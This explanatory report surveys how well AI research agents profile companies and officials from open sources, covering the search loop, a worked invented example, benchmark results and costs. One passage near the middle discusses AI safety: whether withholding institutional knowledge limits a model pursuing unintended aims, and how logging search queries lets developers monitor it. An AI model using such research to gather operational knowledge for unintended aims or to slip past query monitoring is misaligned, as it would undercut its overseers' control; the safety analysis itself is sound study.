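# How well AI agents can research organizations and infrastructure from open sources

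## How does an AI agent research an organization?

Much of what outsiders know about companies, ministries, ports and power stations comes from public sources such as business registers, annual reports, news stories, job adverts and satellite pictures. Journalists, banks, human rights investigators and intelligence services have long used these sources to research organizations. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of this work because developers have connected them to search engines and web browsers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others offer products, usually called "deep research", that take a question, search the web for several minutes and return a report with citations.

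The agent works from open sources, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) for people who investigate international crimes and human rights abuses, says an investigator can obtain this information by observing it (opening a website, looking at a satellite image), buying it from a database that sells to everybody, or requesting it from a public body under a freedom-of-information law. The definition excludes databases open only to police officers and anything an investigator learns by messaging people and asking them. OHCHR treats leaked and hacked files as technically open once they are public, but warns that law and ethics may restrict what an investigator does with them.

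Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the collection and analysis of open sources to answer a specific question. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the open-source strategy of the US intelligence agencies for 2024 to 2026, also defines OSINT as addressing "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". An annual report on a website is an open source, and an analyst who reads it to find out whether a supplier is about to fail is doing OSINT in the broad sense. The work runs from collection through analysis and verification to a report for whoever asked, much as *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes. The value often comes from combining sources. OHCHR warns investigators about a "mosaic effect", in which pieces of public data that reveal little individually reveal a good deal together.

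### What a human analyst produces

Human analysts profile companies under fairly standard headings. The *Company Profile Template* (2021) from Corporate Watch, a British group that investigates corporations, has the researcher list the shareholders, check whether any of them rebelled at recent general meetings, and write a line or two on profitability and on which subsidiaries earn the most. Commercial reports go into more detail on operations. *Company Reports* from ICP, a credit-report vendor, list business activity, markets, clients and suppliers, payment terms, branch offices, and the size of the premises and whether the firm owns or rents them. *Due Diligence* reports from LSEG, a financial data company, can also include bad press, bankruptcy filings and the "ultimate beneficial owner", the person who owns or controls the firm at the end of any chain of holding companies.

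Blank fields in a profile need as much care as full ones, because a missing owner may mean that the analyst did not look or that no public record exists. A good profile makes clear which. Business registers differ a great deal. The investigators' guide Corporate Crimes points out that tax havens typically do not make companies disclose shareholders or directors, and that small firms elsewhere are often exempt. ICP's human investigators also conduct interviews, so the reports they sell can contain facts that no open source holds. Comparing such a report with the work of an AI system that has only a browser would not be quite fair to the AI system.

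### Agents and extraction pipelines

An agent is a language model that chooses each next step, such as a search or a page to open, until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which direct their own process and use of tools, from workflows, whose steps programmers write into code beforehand. An extraction pipeline is a simple workflow in which a language model only reads text and fills in fields.

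A program could download the latest annual report of each of 5,000 furniture makers and pass it to a language model, which enters turnover, headcount and number of sites in three columns. This is a workflow, because people chose the documents, the fields and the point at which the job ends. It costs little to run, it is predictable, and its errors are easy to trace. But if a report doesn't give the headcount, the program leaves that column empty because it has no step for looking elsewhere. An agent might look for the figure in the firm's job adverts or a local newspaper. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

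Choosing documents is a large part of research, but in a pipeline the designers do it. A pipeline's test score therefore measures only how well the model reads the documents they chose.

### The loop, followed through one firm

An agent needs very few tools, which Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce to three actions in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. "Search" sends words to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. "Fetch" returns the content of one page. "Stop" ends the run, and the agent gives its answer. Between actions, the model writes out its planning and analysis as text for its own later use. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) expresses this process as $a_t = \pi(s_{t-1})$, where $a_t$ is the action the agent picks at step $t$ and $s_{t-1}$ is the research state, which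 consists of the current plan and all the evidence and notes so far. The output of each action is added to the state, which the agent then uses to choose its next action.

An agent can take dozens of steps on a single task. Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, on four sets of hard search questions, and it averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task.

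In this invented example, a user asks an agent for a profile of Tolvane Furniture Ltd that covers who owns it, what it makes and where, how it is doing, and who its main customers are.

The agent breaks the request into smaller questions about ownership, products, sites, finances and customers. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a test of business research, can write either a full plan, with areas to investigate, expected sources and criteria for success, or a short list of self-contained questions. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes parallel planning, where the system writes all its questions at the outset, from sequential planning, where each round of questions builds on the answers to the last. Questions about ownership and finances can be planned in parallel, but the agent has to identify Tolvane's largest customer before it can research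 what that customer buys.

**Searching and opening pages.** A search for the firm's name brings up a register entry, a directory that copies the register, the firm's own site and a news item about an insolvency. The agent opens the register entry and finds a company number, an address and two directors, one of whom holds 80 percent of the shares. An agent may instead rely on search snippets alone, which are only a line or two long. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did this in 20 of 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a set of questions with deliberately hard-to-find answers. Some pages also block automated visitors, and about 8 percent of MiroThinker's steps on the same questions ended at such a block. An agent can also choose badly among the pages that do open. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on how that company built its research product, Simon Willison (2025) quotes its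 engineers on early agents that consistently chose content farms, written to rank high in search engines, over more authoritative sources further down the list.

**Extracting facts with their sources.** For each fact, the agent records a value, a source and a date, such as "majority shareholder: the managing director, 80 percent; register entry, March". Tolvane's annual report gives its turnover and lists its main workshop and a second one that opened last year. It also includes two details that look minor: Tolvane sells its hotel furniture under the brand name Larkfold, and an unnamed hotel group bought almost a third of the year's output.

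**Resolving names.** Entity resolution means deciding whether two names refer to the same firm, person or place. Errors can add false facts to a profile or leave out true ones. The insolvent company in the news item is Tolvane Interiors Ltd, a shopfitter in another city. The agent compares company numbers, addresses and directors, finds no match, and leaves the insolvency out. Larkfold presents the reverse problem, because two names that look unrelated refer to one business.

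Job adverts are harder to match to a company, because employers write them carelessly. One is for an upholsterer at the address of the second workshop. The address identifies the employer, and the job shows that the workshop makes sofas. Another advert, from "Tolvane" with no address, is for a fitter to work on customers' premises. The agent attributes it to the furniture maker, but the shopfitter placed it, so the agent adds three false facts to the profile.

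**Finding the gaps and searching again.** The agent compares its notes with its plan and finds that the customer field is still empty. But it now has better search words from the annual report than the user gave it. A search for Larkfold together with hotels leads to a press release from Merrow Hotels (also invented) about new beds and desks from Larkfold in 22 of its hotels. The release doesn't contain the word "Tolvane". A further search on Merrow shows that the refurbishment will continue for two more years, which is a clue to Tolvane's future orders. A careful agent would still mark Merrow as the *likely* big customer, because the release proves that it buys from Tolvane but not that it bought a third of the output.

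This step is difficult because a model has to recognise what information it lacks and then turn that gap into a workable search. In the research that Shi and colleagues review, language models often express more confidence than their accuracy warrants. A model that produces a plausible headcount from memory will not look the number up. Vague or repetitive queries were the most common failure on BrowseComp for both models that Yu and colleagues tested, occurring in 47 of 100 tasks for MiroThinker and 41 for GPT-5-mini.

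**Stopping.** An agent gets no clear signal that a profile is complete, so designers limit how long it can run. The *DRBench* agent, for example, runs until it finishes or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Stopping too soon can ruin an otherwise competent run. On XBench-DS, a set of questions that each take several searches, Yu and colleagues recorded premature stopping in 75 of 100 tasks for GPT-5-mini and in 1 for MiroThinker. GPT-5-mini answered 41 percent correctly and MiroThinker 73 percent, although poor queries were equally rare in both. A larger model, GPT-5, assigned these error labels, using categories that people had drawn up from sample runs. The counts show that two models that search about equally well can differ greatly in persistence, but neither model was near the frontier by late 2026, so the counts are a poor guide to what the best agents do now.

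**Writing up.** The agent arranges its notes under headings and attaches the sources. Because reports usually follow a standard outline, the model may fill an empty heading with plausible claims that its notes don't support. Yu and colleagues checked 100 reports from each of two research systems for claims that the evidence didn't support. They found such claims in 25 reports from the system that ran on GPT-5 and in 80 from the one that ran on Step-3.5-Flash. In Tolvane's case, the agent might write a confident sentence about export markets because company profiles usually have one.

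Larger jobs often go to several agents at once. Yipeng Yu's *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a lead agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to subagents, reads their results and decides whether to send them out again. At the end, a separate agent checks that each claim has a source. Willison quotes Anthropic's example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. A group of agents found the answers by dividing up the list, while a single agent that searched for them one after another did not. Anthropic was using its mid-2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and such groups used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Using a group would help little with one furniture maker but more with an entire sector, where most of the difficulty is the number of organizations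 to cover.

### Why fixed retrieval misses the chain

Before agents, developers usually connected language models to documents through retrieval-augmented generation. Somebody loads documents into a store, the system finds the passages that best match the user's question, and the model writes an answer from them. Shi and colleagues describe the standard version as a fixed workflow with a single reasoning step over a pre-indexed collection.

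Suppose that store holds 100,000 business documents, including all the Tolvane ones, and the user asks who Tolvane Furniture's main customers are. The passage about the unnamed hotel group matches the question well, as do several pages about the shopfitter, because they repeat the word "Tolvane". The Merrow press release contains neither the firm's name nor the word "customer", so it may rank no higher than any other announcement about hotel furniture. The model will probably answer that the main customer is a hotel group whose name is not public. The retrieved text fully supports this answer, but the research should not stop there.

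The word "Larkfold" connects the question to the press release, but the user did not know that word. In fixed retrieval, the documents depend only on the question, $D = R(q)$. An agent's search at step $t$ depends on the question and everything it has read so far, $u_t = f(q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$. Once the agent has read the annual report, it can search for the brand name. Matching by meaning instead of exact words helps fixed retrieval somewhat, because a text about hotel beds is close in meaning to a question about a furniture maker's customers. But it cannot identify which of many hotel-bed announcements concerns Tolvane, or return a press release that nobody loaded into the store.

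The same dependence lets early mistakes affect later searches. If the agent had accepted the shopfitter's insolvency as Tolvane's, it would have searched next for the creditors and the administrator, and each new page would have seemed to confirm that Tolvane was insolvent. Shi and colleagues list accumulated noise and error, extra time and extra computing among the drawbacks of sequential planning.

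Agents recover from some mistakes. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, 72 percent of MiroThinker's steps contained a technical error, such as typing a web address into the search tool, but it still answered 63 percent of the questions. A failed search usually returns no results or an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, but misidentifying an organization produces no error message.

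### Precision, recall and F1

The finished Tolvane profile contains 40 claims, and a human checker finds 36 of them correct. Three of the four wrong claims come from the shopfitter's job advert, and the fourth is a headcount from an old annual report. The checker also searches open sources thoroughly by hand and lists 60 facts about Tolvane under the headings the user asked for.

Precision is the share of reported facts that are correct:

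$$P = 36/40 = 0.90$$

Recall is the share of the facts to be found that the agent reported correctly:

$$R = 36/60 = 0.60$$

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.60}{0.90 + 0.60} = 0.72$$

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be easy to game. An agent that reports one correct fact about Tolvane and stops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/60. These average 0.51, but the agent's F1 is only 0.03.

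If the agent had recognised the stray advert as the shopfitter's, it would have reported 37 facts, 36 of them correct, for a precision of 0.97, an unchanged recall and an F1 of 0.74. If it had made that mistake but searched longer and found 12 more true facts, precision would be 0.92, recall 0.80 and F1 0.86. Stopping early therefore lowered the F1 of Tolvane's profile more than the confusion with its namesake did. F1 weights every fact equally, however, and a user may care far more about a wrong owner than about a dozen missing product lines.

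Recall also depends on who made the list of 60. A checker can test precision by following the agent's citations, but measuring recall requires someone to establish independently what there was to find. A short list taken only from the register would make the agent's recall look higher than it is. If the agent reports a true fact that isn't on the list, the checker may even count it as an error unless they verify it.

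### From single facts to operational knowledge

Tests of these agents involve very different tasks, and a high score on one test is weak evidence of how an agent would do on another. Most of these tasks fall into four levels.

| Level | Example | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Tolvane's majority shareholder | The answer matches the record |
| Profile: a structured set of sourced facts about one organization, person or facility | The 40 facts on ownership, sites, finances and customers | Precision and recall over facts |
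| Relationship map: a network of firms or other bodies with supply, ownership or partnership links | Tolvane, its timber and fabric suppliers, Merrow Hotels | Precision and recall over links |
| Operational knowledge: knowledge correct, complete and current enough to act on successfully | What a timber merchant must know to win Tolvane's business | The merchant gets the order |

Entity resolution matters more in a map than in a profile because one false match creates other false links. If an agent treats the two Tolvanes as a single firm, every supplier and creditor of the shopfitter is wrongly linked to the furniture maker. The public record also covers some relationships better than others. Merrow announced its new beds because guests might like to hear about them, but companies rarely announce routine purchases such as glue.

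Operational knowledge is different in kind because no checker's list defines it. The timber merchant needs to know who decides on purchases, which grades of wood the workshops use, when the current supply contract ends and where lorries unload. A profile with an F1 of 0.72 could lack all of this. If the merchant needs five particular facts, and each independently has a 0.60 chance of being in the profile, the chance of having all five is roughly 8 percent ($0.6^5$). An agent that knows which five to look for should do much better. But some of these facts may be known only to Tolvane's staff, and since recall counts only findable facts, even a profile with perfect recall would lack them.

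How much research is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a merchant sends an offer to the wrong person at Tolvane, it will probably reach the right one by internal mail, and the merchant loses a day. The same profile is much less useful when a first error ends the attempt.

The fourth level matters for one approach to AI safety, which is to build systems that have general abilities but lack knowledge of institutions, such as how a particular ministry reaches decisions, who runs a utility, or which firms depend on which. Such a system would have less knowledge to act on if it came to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. But if developers also give it general tools, it could use them to find this information. The agent in the example started with a company's name and a browser, and had no prior knowledge of the firm.

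If agents can find only single facts and patchy profiles, leaving institutional knowledge out of a model's training provides real protection even when the model can browse the web. If they can find operational knowledge with little effort, the omission only delays the system while it does the research. Developers would then have to restrict the tools instead, by limiting which pages the system can open or having someone monitor its searches. Monitoring is possible because an agent that has to look up who runs a utility sends its queries through a search tool, where developers can log them, whereas a model can use what it learned in training without leaving a record of looking it up.

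## How well do agents find facts about companies?

Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks about companies come from finance, where people do this research for a living and can tell a good answer from a bad one. In an early example, *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) tested agents running on five models on the kind of messy web research that is routine in finance and consulting. Agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview did substantially better than those on GPT-4o, and the best design let an agent delegate parts of a task to subagents.

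Those models are now more than two years old, and agents' progress since then varies by task. Benchmark scores often combine three tasks: finding one figure, completing a list, and writing a report that somebody grades. An agent can be good at one and poor at another.

### Finding one figure

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions, most of which an agent can answer from the filings of listed companies. One sample question is whether Centene, an American health insurer, had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. The agent has to know that insurers owe a rebate if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care, and then calculate that share from the medical costs and premium revenue in Centene's annual reports. One model passed every check by answering that Centene as a whole owed nothing in either year and came closer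 in 2020, when it spent 86.2 percent of premiums on care against a minimum of up to 85 percent.

The agent gets two hours and six tools, including a search of the US regulator's database of company filings, a web search and a calculator. Three language models grade the answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer that fails a "dealbreaker" check gets no credit. On October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led 81 models with 65.4 percent. Under a stricter rule, where an answer counts only if it passes every check, the best result was 55.8 percent.

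That average covers a good deal of analysis as well as research. The best scores were 82 percent for extracting and calculating reported figures, 83 percent for summarizing and comparing filings, 52 percent for comparing valuations across a group of firms, and 35 percent for building financial models. The 82 percent score is a better estimate of how well agents find facts than the 65 percent average.

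Even 82 percent probably understates how well agents do at plain lookup. Models did best on simple retrieval in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, and Vals AI replaced those easier question types in version 2. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 in May 2026 with 64.4 percent, close to the 65.4 percent that Gemini 4 Argon scored on version 2 in October. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 51.5 percent on version 2, 14 points behind Gemini 4 Argon.

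Some facts take a chain of searches to find, as with Tolvane's largest customer. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests such chains with 80 public questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that have short, checkable answers. The project belongs to the Chinese bank ICBC and drew on experts from more than 40 organizations. One question starts from a Barclays research note that listed the fund platform Allfunds among the assets BNP Paribas planned to sell. The agent has to name the stock exchange operator that announced a takeover of Allfunds in January 2026 and give the record level of assets Allfunds reached in September 2025. The answer is Deutsche Börse and 1.7 trillion euros. A language model marks each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit.

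The best system in Li and colleagues' April 2026 runs was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It answered 59 percent of questions correctly across the two languages. GPT-5.5 without the framework answered 27.5 percent correctly, so the framework's tools and agent loop more than doubled the model's score.

These scores are low partly because the questions were designed to be hard. If more than one of three strong models could solve a draft question directly, its writer had to make it harder. More than 70 percent of the tasks are at the hardest level, which typically requires more than five sources and more than eight steps. Most of what people want to know about a company is easier to find. The runs also predate the frontier models of late 2026.

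Agents also have trouble reading images. Google's research agent, Gemini Deep Research, scored 61.8 percent on the Chinese questions that involved only text and 52.5 percent on all the Chinese questions, which implies that it correctly answered 21 of 34 text questions and none of the six that required reading a chart or other image. This matters for company research because annual reports often show ownership structures and maps of sites only as images.

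Users would lose less from wrong answers if agents could tell them which ones to doubt. Li and colleagues had each system state its confidence, sorted the answers into groups by confidence, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} \frac{|S_k|}{N}\left(\text{acc}(S_k) - \text{conf}(S_k)\right)^2}$$

Here $S_k$ is the $k$-th group of answers and $N$ is the total number of answers. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence has an error of zero. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had an error of 46 percentage points. Grok 3's research mode had an error of 85 points because it stated almost full confidence in its answers, but only 7.5 percent of them were correct.

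*FinFIRST* (2026) measures finding information separately from using it. More than 50 finance experts contributed to its 123 tasks, and graders award points for individual steps as well as for the final answer. Claude Opus 5 did best of 15 model configurations, with 87.6 percent of the points, but it passed only 69.1 percent of the tasks under the strict standard. Across the models, scores were lower for calculating and forming an answer than for getting the raw information. Of the attempts that reached a correct answer, 17.5 percent lacked a complete chain of evidence, so a user could not have fully traced the answer to its sources.

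### Completing a list

Many questions about organizations have a list as their answer, such as all the subsidiaries of a firm or all the contractors of a ministry. The agent has to collect members from several places, work out which names refer to the same organization and decide when to stop. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests this with 900 questions in 17 fields. The paper gives the example of a user who needs a list of all semiconductor companies that trade below 20 times earnings and have a presence in Southeast Asia.

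The questions in DeepSearchQA are tidier than that, because their writers tied them to dated or unchanging sources to keep the answers stable. In one question, the agent has to use two named websites to find the years from 2020 to 2023 in which NVIDIA's share price rose by more than 125 percent and US output grew by more than 2.5 percent. Three reviewers researched each question independently before the team accepted its answer. DeepSearchQA measures how well agents complete lists, but only a small part of it concerns companies, and even less concerns lists of companies.

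Gupta and colleagues score each answer by F1 and average the scores. They also report how often the agent's list $S$ contains exactly the items in the correct list $G$. The second measure is much harsher on long lists. An agent with an independent 0.95 chance of finding each item finds all the items on a ten-item list only about 60 percent of the time.

In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini Deep Research reached an F1 of 0.82, and 66 percent of its lists were fully correct. Another 10 percent contained every correct item plus at least one wrong one, because the agent kept adding items after it should have stopped. Some of the remaining lists left out obscure items.

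Scores have risen quickly since. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an F1 of 0.95 in LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* table in July 2026. Scores on the strict measure have risen less, at least with limited tools. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard in August 2026, with 574 complete lists out of 745, or 77 percent. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, let its agents read only the excerpts that search engines return. An agent that could open whole pages would probably have done better.

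Claude Opus 5 reached that 77 percent largely because it could keep searching. With the same search engine, it completed 35 percent of the lists with one turn to search, 58 percent with five turns and 77 percent with 25. In one failure that OpenRouter describes, the agent had to find universities that appear in three different rankings. It never searched separately for one of the rankings, found two of the five universities, and stopped even though it was only 55 percent confident in its answer.

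Agents also give up at obstacles. Gupta and colleagues describe a question about the punctuality of American airports. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, but stopped when it could not open the file. Gemini Deep Research came across the same data, went on to other sources and got part of the answer. Running an agent repeatedly helps. The share of fully correct lists rose from 67 percent with one attempt per question to 86 percent with eight. If the 86 percent includes every question for which at least one of the eight lists was right, a user would still need a way to pick the right list.

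A statistical office or some other publisher has fixed the membership of all these lists. Results are far worse when nobody has. *TaxoBench* (2026) had agents look for the scientific papers that experts cite on a topic. The best of seven agents, which used OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest recall was 25 percent, and these agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Experts choose their citations partly by taste, so some of those misses are not really errors. But a request for every firm in a niche industry poses the same difficulty, because no single page defines the list. Scores on such requests would probably be far below the 0.95 on DeepSearchQA.

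### Writing a report

ICBCBench also contains 40 public assignments for long reports, on subjects such as the digital operations of banks. Each has two to five explicit objectives. Financial experts drafted a scoring sheet for every assignment, usually with 12 to 16 items, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does the grading. The total score is

$$S = 0.8 \times S_{\text{expert}} + 0.1 \times S_{\text{citation}} + 0.1 \times S_{\text{source}}$$

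where the three parts are the score on the experts' sheet, the share of cited statements that the cited page supports, and the authority and freshness of the sources.

OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a product from early 2025, had the best English total, 71.8 out of 100. GPT-5.5, which is more than a year newer, got 62.7. Almost all of this gap comes from the scoring formula. Li and colleagues give citation and source scores for only three of the 19 systems. The other systems' totals equal 80 percent of their expert scores, as if they had earned zero on the remaining 20 points. On expert score alone, o3 Deep Research got 78.6 and GPT-5.5 got 78.4. The highest expert score was 82.2, for OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

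A high report score is weak evidence that a system gets facts right. Kimi K2.5 earned the highest expert score of all, 77.0, for its Chinese reports, but answered only 10 percent of the Chinese factual questions correctly. Grok 3's research mode scored 10 percent on the English questions, while experts gave its English reports 70.5. Li and colleagues call this an "illusion of competence". Both systems write fluent, well-organized prose in the tone of a professional analyst, which earns points on the grading sheets. Citations only partly help readers. In o3 Deep Research's English reports, the cited page supported 74 percent of the cited statements. For the rest, the page either did not support the statement or would not open.

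Small differences between report scores mean little. Two human experts grading the same report differed by 15 points on average, and the language model's scores differed from the experts' by 12. That comparison used only 36 samples, and Li and colleagues had removed those the experts agreed on least.

*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades accuracy separately, although its 150 tasks come from trending topics on social media and are not specifically about companies. A typical task is to list the Chinese universities in the top 100 of a world ranking and analyze their strengths and weaknesses. Graders first check whether the report contains what the user requested, then use web searches to verify the claims in those parts. All 17 systems scored between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 for including the requested content, but between 0.61 and 0.84 for factual accuracy. GPT-5.4 with search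 tools was the most accurate, and o3 Deep Research was near the bottom with 0.62.

### Which job has improved most

The fairest comparisons test an older and a newer system on the same questions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the older system's score and a perfect score the newer system closed.

| Job | Test | Older system | Newer system | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
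| Finding one figure | Factual questions, Li and colleagues | o3 Deep Research: 35% | OpenClaw with GPT-5.5: 59% | 37% |
| Completing a list | F1, Gupta and colleagues and LLM Reference | Gemini Deep Research: 0.82 | Kimi K3: 0.95 | 72% |
| Writing a report | Experts' sheet in English, Li and colleagues | o3 Deep Research: 78.6 | OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82.2 | 17% |

Agents have improved most at completing lists, and that gain took about seven months, while the other two rows in the table span more than a year. Moonshot did not disclose which tools Kimi K3 used, so some of the gain may come from better tools rather than a better model. Finding a single figure was already the easiest task, and the 59 percent in the table is for questions that their writers deliberately made hard.

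Report scores have improved least. This may reflect the grading as much as the reports, since a grading sheet that gives nearly 80 points to a system from early 2025 leaves little room for later systems to score higher. Accuracy within reports seems to have improved more. On Han and colleagues' measure, GPT-5.4 closed 57 percent of the gap between o3 Deep Research's score and a perfect score.

### What a question costs

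In the spring of 2025, the o3 model scored 48.3 percent on the first version of Finance Agent at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to the news site The Decoder. A year and a half later, MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 56.3 percent on the harder version 2 for 7 cents per answer, about a fiftieth of the price. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" that the price of any given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That would be a factor of 47 over a year and a half ($13^{1.5}$), so company research seems to be getting cheaper at about the usual rate for AI.

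The best available answers have not become cheaper. Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 per question on Vals AI's test, more than o3. A high price also doesn't guarantee a good result. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.82 per question and scored 53.5 percent, slightly below the 7-cent model.

The spread is similar for lists. On OpenRouter's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 77 percent at $3.32 per question, and 76.5 percent at $1.69 with a different search engine. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna completed 73 percent of its lists at 10 cents each. Luna attempted only 100 questions, so its score has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and it may be as good as Opus 5 on this test.

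Asking ten questions about each of 10,000 companies would cost $10,000 at 10 cents a question and $332,000 at $3.32. Cost therefore hardly limits broad research any more for users who can accept a cheap model's error rate. They would still have to pay for checking the answers, which these prices don't include.

### Memorized answers and frozen pages

A score overstates an agent's research ability if the model's training data included the questions and answers. Vals AI guards against this by scoring agents only on 450 private questions. The DeepSearchQA questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that memorization can inflate scores on them over time. Memorization could explain part of the rise from 0.82 to 0.95. However, Claude Opus 5 failed on 65 percent of the lists when it had only one turn to search, which suggests that memorization did little to raise its score. There is no such evidence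 for Kimi K3.

Li and colleagues keep 60 further tasks hidden and compared scores on the public and hidden sets. Models that had memorized the public questions should have done worse on the hidden ones. On the English factual questions, several systems did far better on the hidden set. OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 37.5 to 85 percent and Gemini Deep Research from 50 to 75 percent. On the Chinese questions, most of the leading systems did worse, and the agent framework DeerFlow with GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 45 percent. The hidden scores move in steps of 5 points, which suggests about 20 questions per language, and the English ones were probably easier. Li and colleagues ran the systems in April 2026, before their paper came out, so the models had little chance to learn the public questions. The hidden set will be more useful for judging future models.

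Another problem is that the web changes. If a publisher removes or revises a page, a correct answer in DeepSearchQA may become impossible to find or no longer match the graders' list. FutureSearch, the company behind the 2024 tests of finance and consulting tasks, avoids this in its Deep Research Bench. According to Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page, agents receive pages from a stored snapshot of the internet and can take up to 50 actions per attempt. Depending on the task, scoring uses precision, recall, F1 or a right-or-wrong mark. Because the pages stay the same, a model from 2026 can be compared fairly with one from 2025. But the snapshot contains only saved pages, and agents using it never have to notice that a page has gone out of date.

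### Companies and facts that the tests leave out

Tolvane Furniture would not appear in any of these benchmarks. Finance Agent is built on the filings of public companies. The factual questions in ICBCBench come from a collection of over 20,000 financial research reports, which analysts mostly write about companies that investors can buy into. Such companies publish long, audited documents in standard formats, and many news sites repeat the main figures. A private firm with 80 employees may leave a register entry, a website and a few job adverts. Agents would probably make more mistakes about it, because there are fewer sources to cross-check and it is easier to confuse with a namesake. But there is also less to find, so recall might not fall much. None of these benchmarks measures either effect.

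Language also affects how well agents do, and its effect is hard to predict. On the public factual questions in ICBCBench, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 scored 50 percent in English and 67.5 percent in Chinese, while Doubao, a Chinese product, scored 37.5 percent in English and 20 percent in Chinese. Li and colleagues suspect that some frameworks came with search and reading tools that suit Chinese financial documents. If so, an agent's results in Polish or Vietnamese would depend on how well its search engine covers those languages, and a good English score would be weak evidence of how it would do in them.

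Most current benchmarks don't test whether an agent finds recent changes, which is their largest omission for anyone who wants to act on the answers. Their questions specify dates to keep the answers from changing, so they don't penalize an agent for relying on old pages. Gupta and colleagues propose that later versions include questions whose answers change, such as the current members of a British parliamentary committee. An agent that relied on two-year-old pages would do well on most current benchmarks but fail that question.

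## How well do agents establish who holds which post?

The timber merchant who wants Tolvane's business needs to know who decides on purchases there. Finance benchmarks hardly test this, because most of their questions are about figures. The best evidence comes from political science, where scholars who study how people rise in government need the career histories of thousands of ministers, governors and party officials. Research assistants have spent years compiling these histories by hand, and agents' results can be compared with theirs.

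### What the work takes by hand

The Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *WhoGov dataset* covers 58,670 cabinet members in 177 countries, up to 2023. A related project, Paths to Power, adds ministers' education, social background and earlier occupations for 141 countries. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paths to Power took more than 30 research assistants several years. When two assistants coded the same minister, they agreed about 80 percent of the time, and less than 70 percent on some variables.

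Datasets made this way go out of date because every update takes thousands more hours. Zhu and colleagues name two widely used datasets on national leaders that nobody has updated for a decade or more. They also point out that existing data mostly covers people at the top and largely leaves out the mid-level bureaucrats and local officials who carry out most policy.

### Searching first, then filling in a form

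Zhu and colleagues automated this work in two stages, synthesis and coding. In synthesis, an agent searches the web for information about one official, opens pages and keeps a running report with its sources. In coding, a language model extracts a row for each post from that report, with the organization, the title and the start and end dates. Three experiments measured how much each stage contributes.

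The first experiment tested coding alone. It used 197 Chinese officials, from city mayors to national ministers, whose careers research assistants had already coded, mainly from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. The language models got the encyclopedia pages and the same coding rules. Grok-4.1-Fast, a cheap model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 0.11 higher in F1 than the human records, and the leading models recovered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true posts. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to fatigue and selective reading, which lead people to skip minor posts in long careers. Part of the gap may also exist because the human records were made earlier, and editors could have added posts to the pages before the models read them.

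The second experiment, unlike the first, required the agent to search for information. It covered 198 American politicians (cabinet members, state governors and members of Congress) and 200 ministers from 36 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The agent started with each official's name and approximate role, and used about 22 web pages per official. For comparison, the same model filled in the same form from the official's Wikipedia page, which volunteers may have been improving for years. In another version, the agent had no access to Wikipedia.

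With the agent's reports, F1 rose from about 0.77 to between 0.87 and 0.89. The first two rows of the table give the average change from the Wikipedia baseline, after adjusting for differences between models and samples. The last two rows come from the third experiment.

| What the model read before filling in the form | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from an agent with the whole web | +14.7 points | +31.4 | −5.2 |
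| Report from an agent without Wikipedia | +11.7 | +24.3 | −4.1 |
| Passages the agent had selected | +10.4 | +17.2 | −0.9 |
| The same web pages in full | +4.5 | +8.8 | −2.8 |

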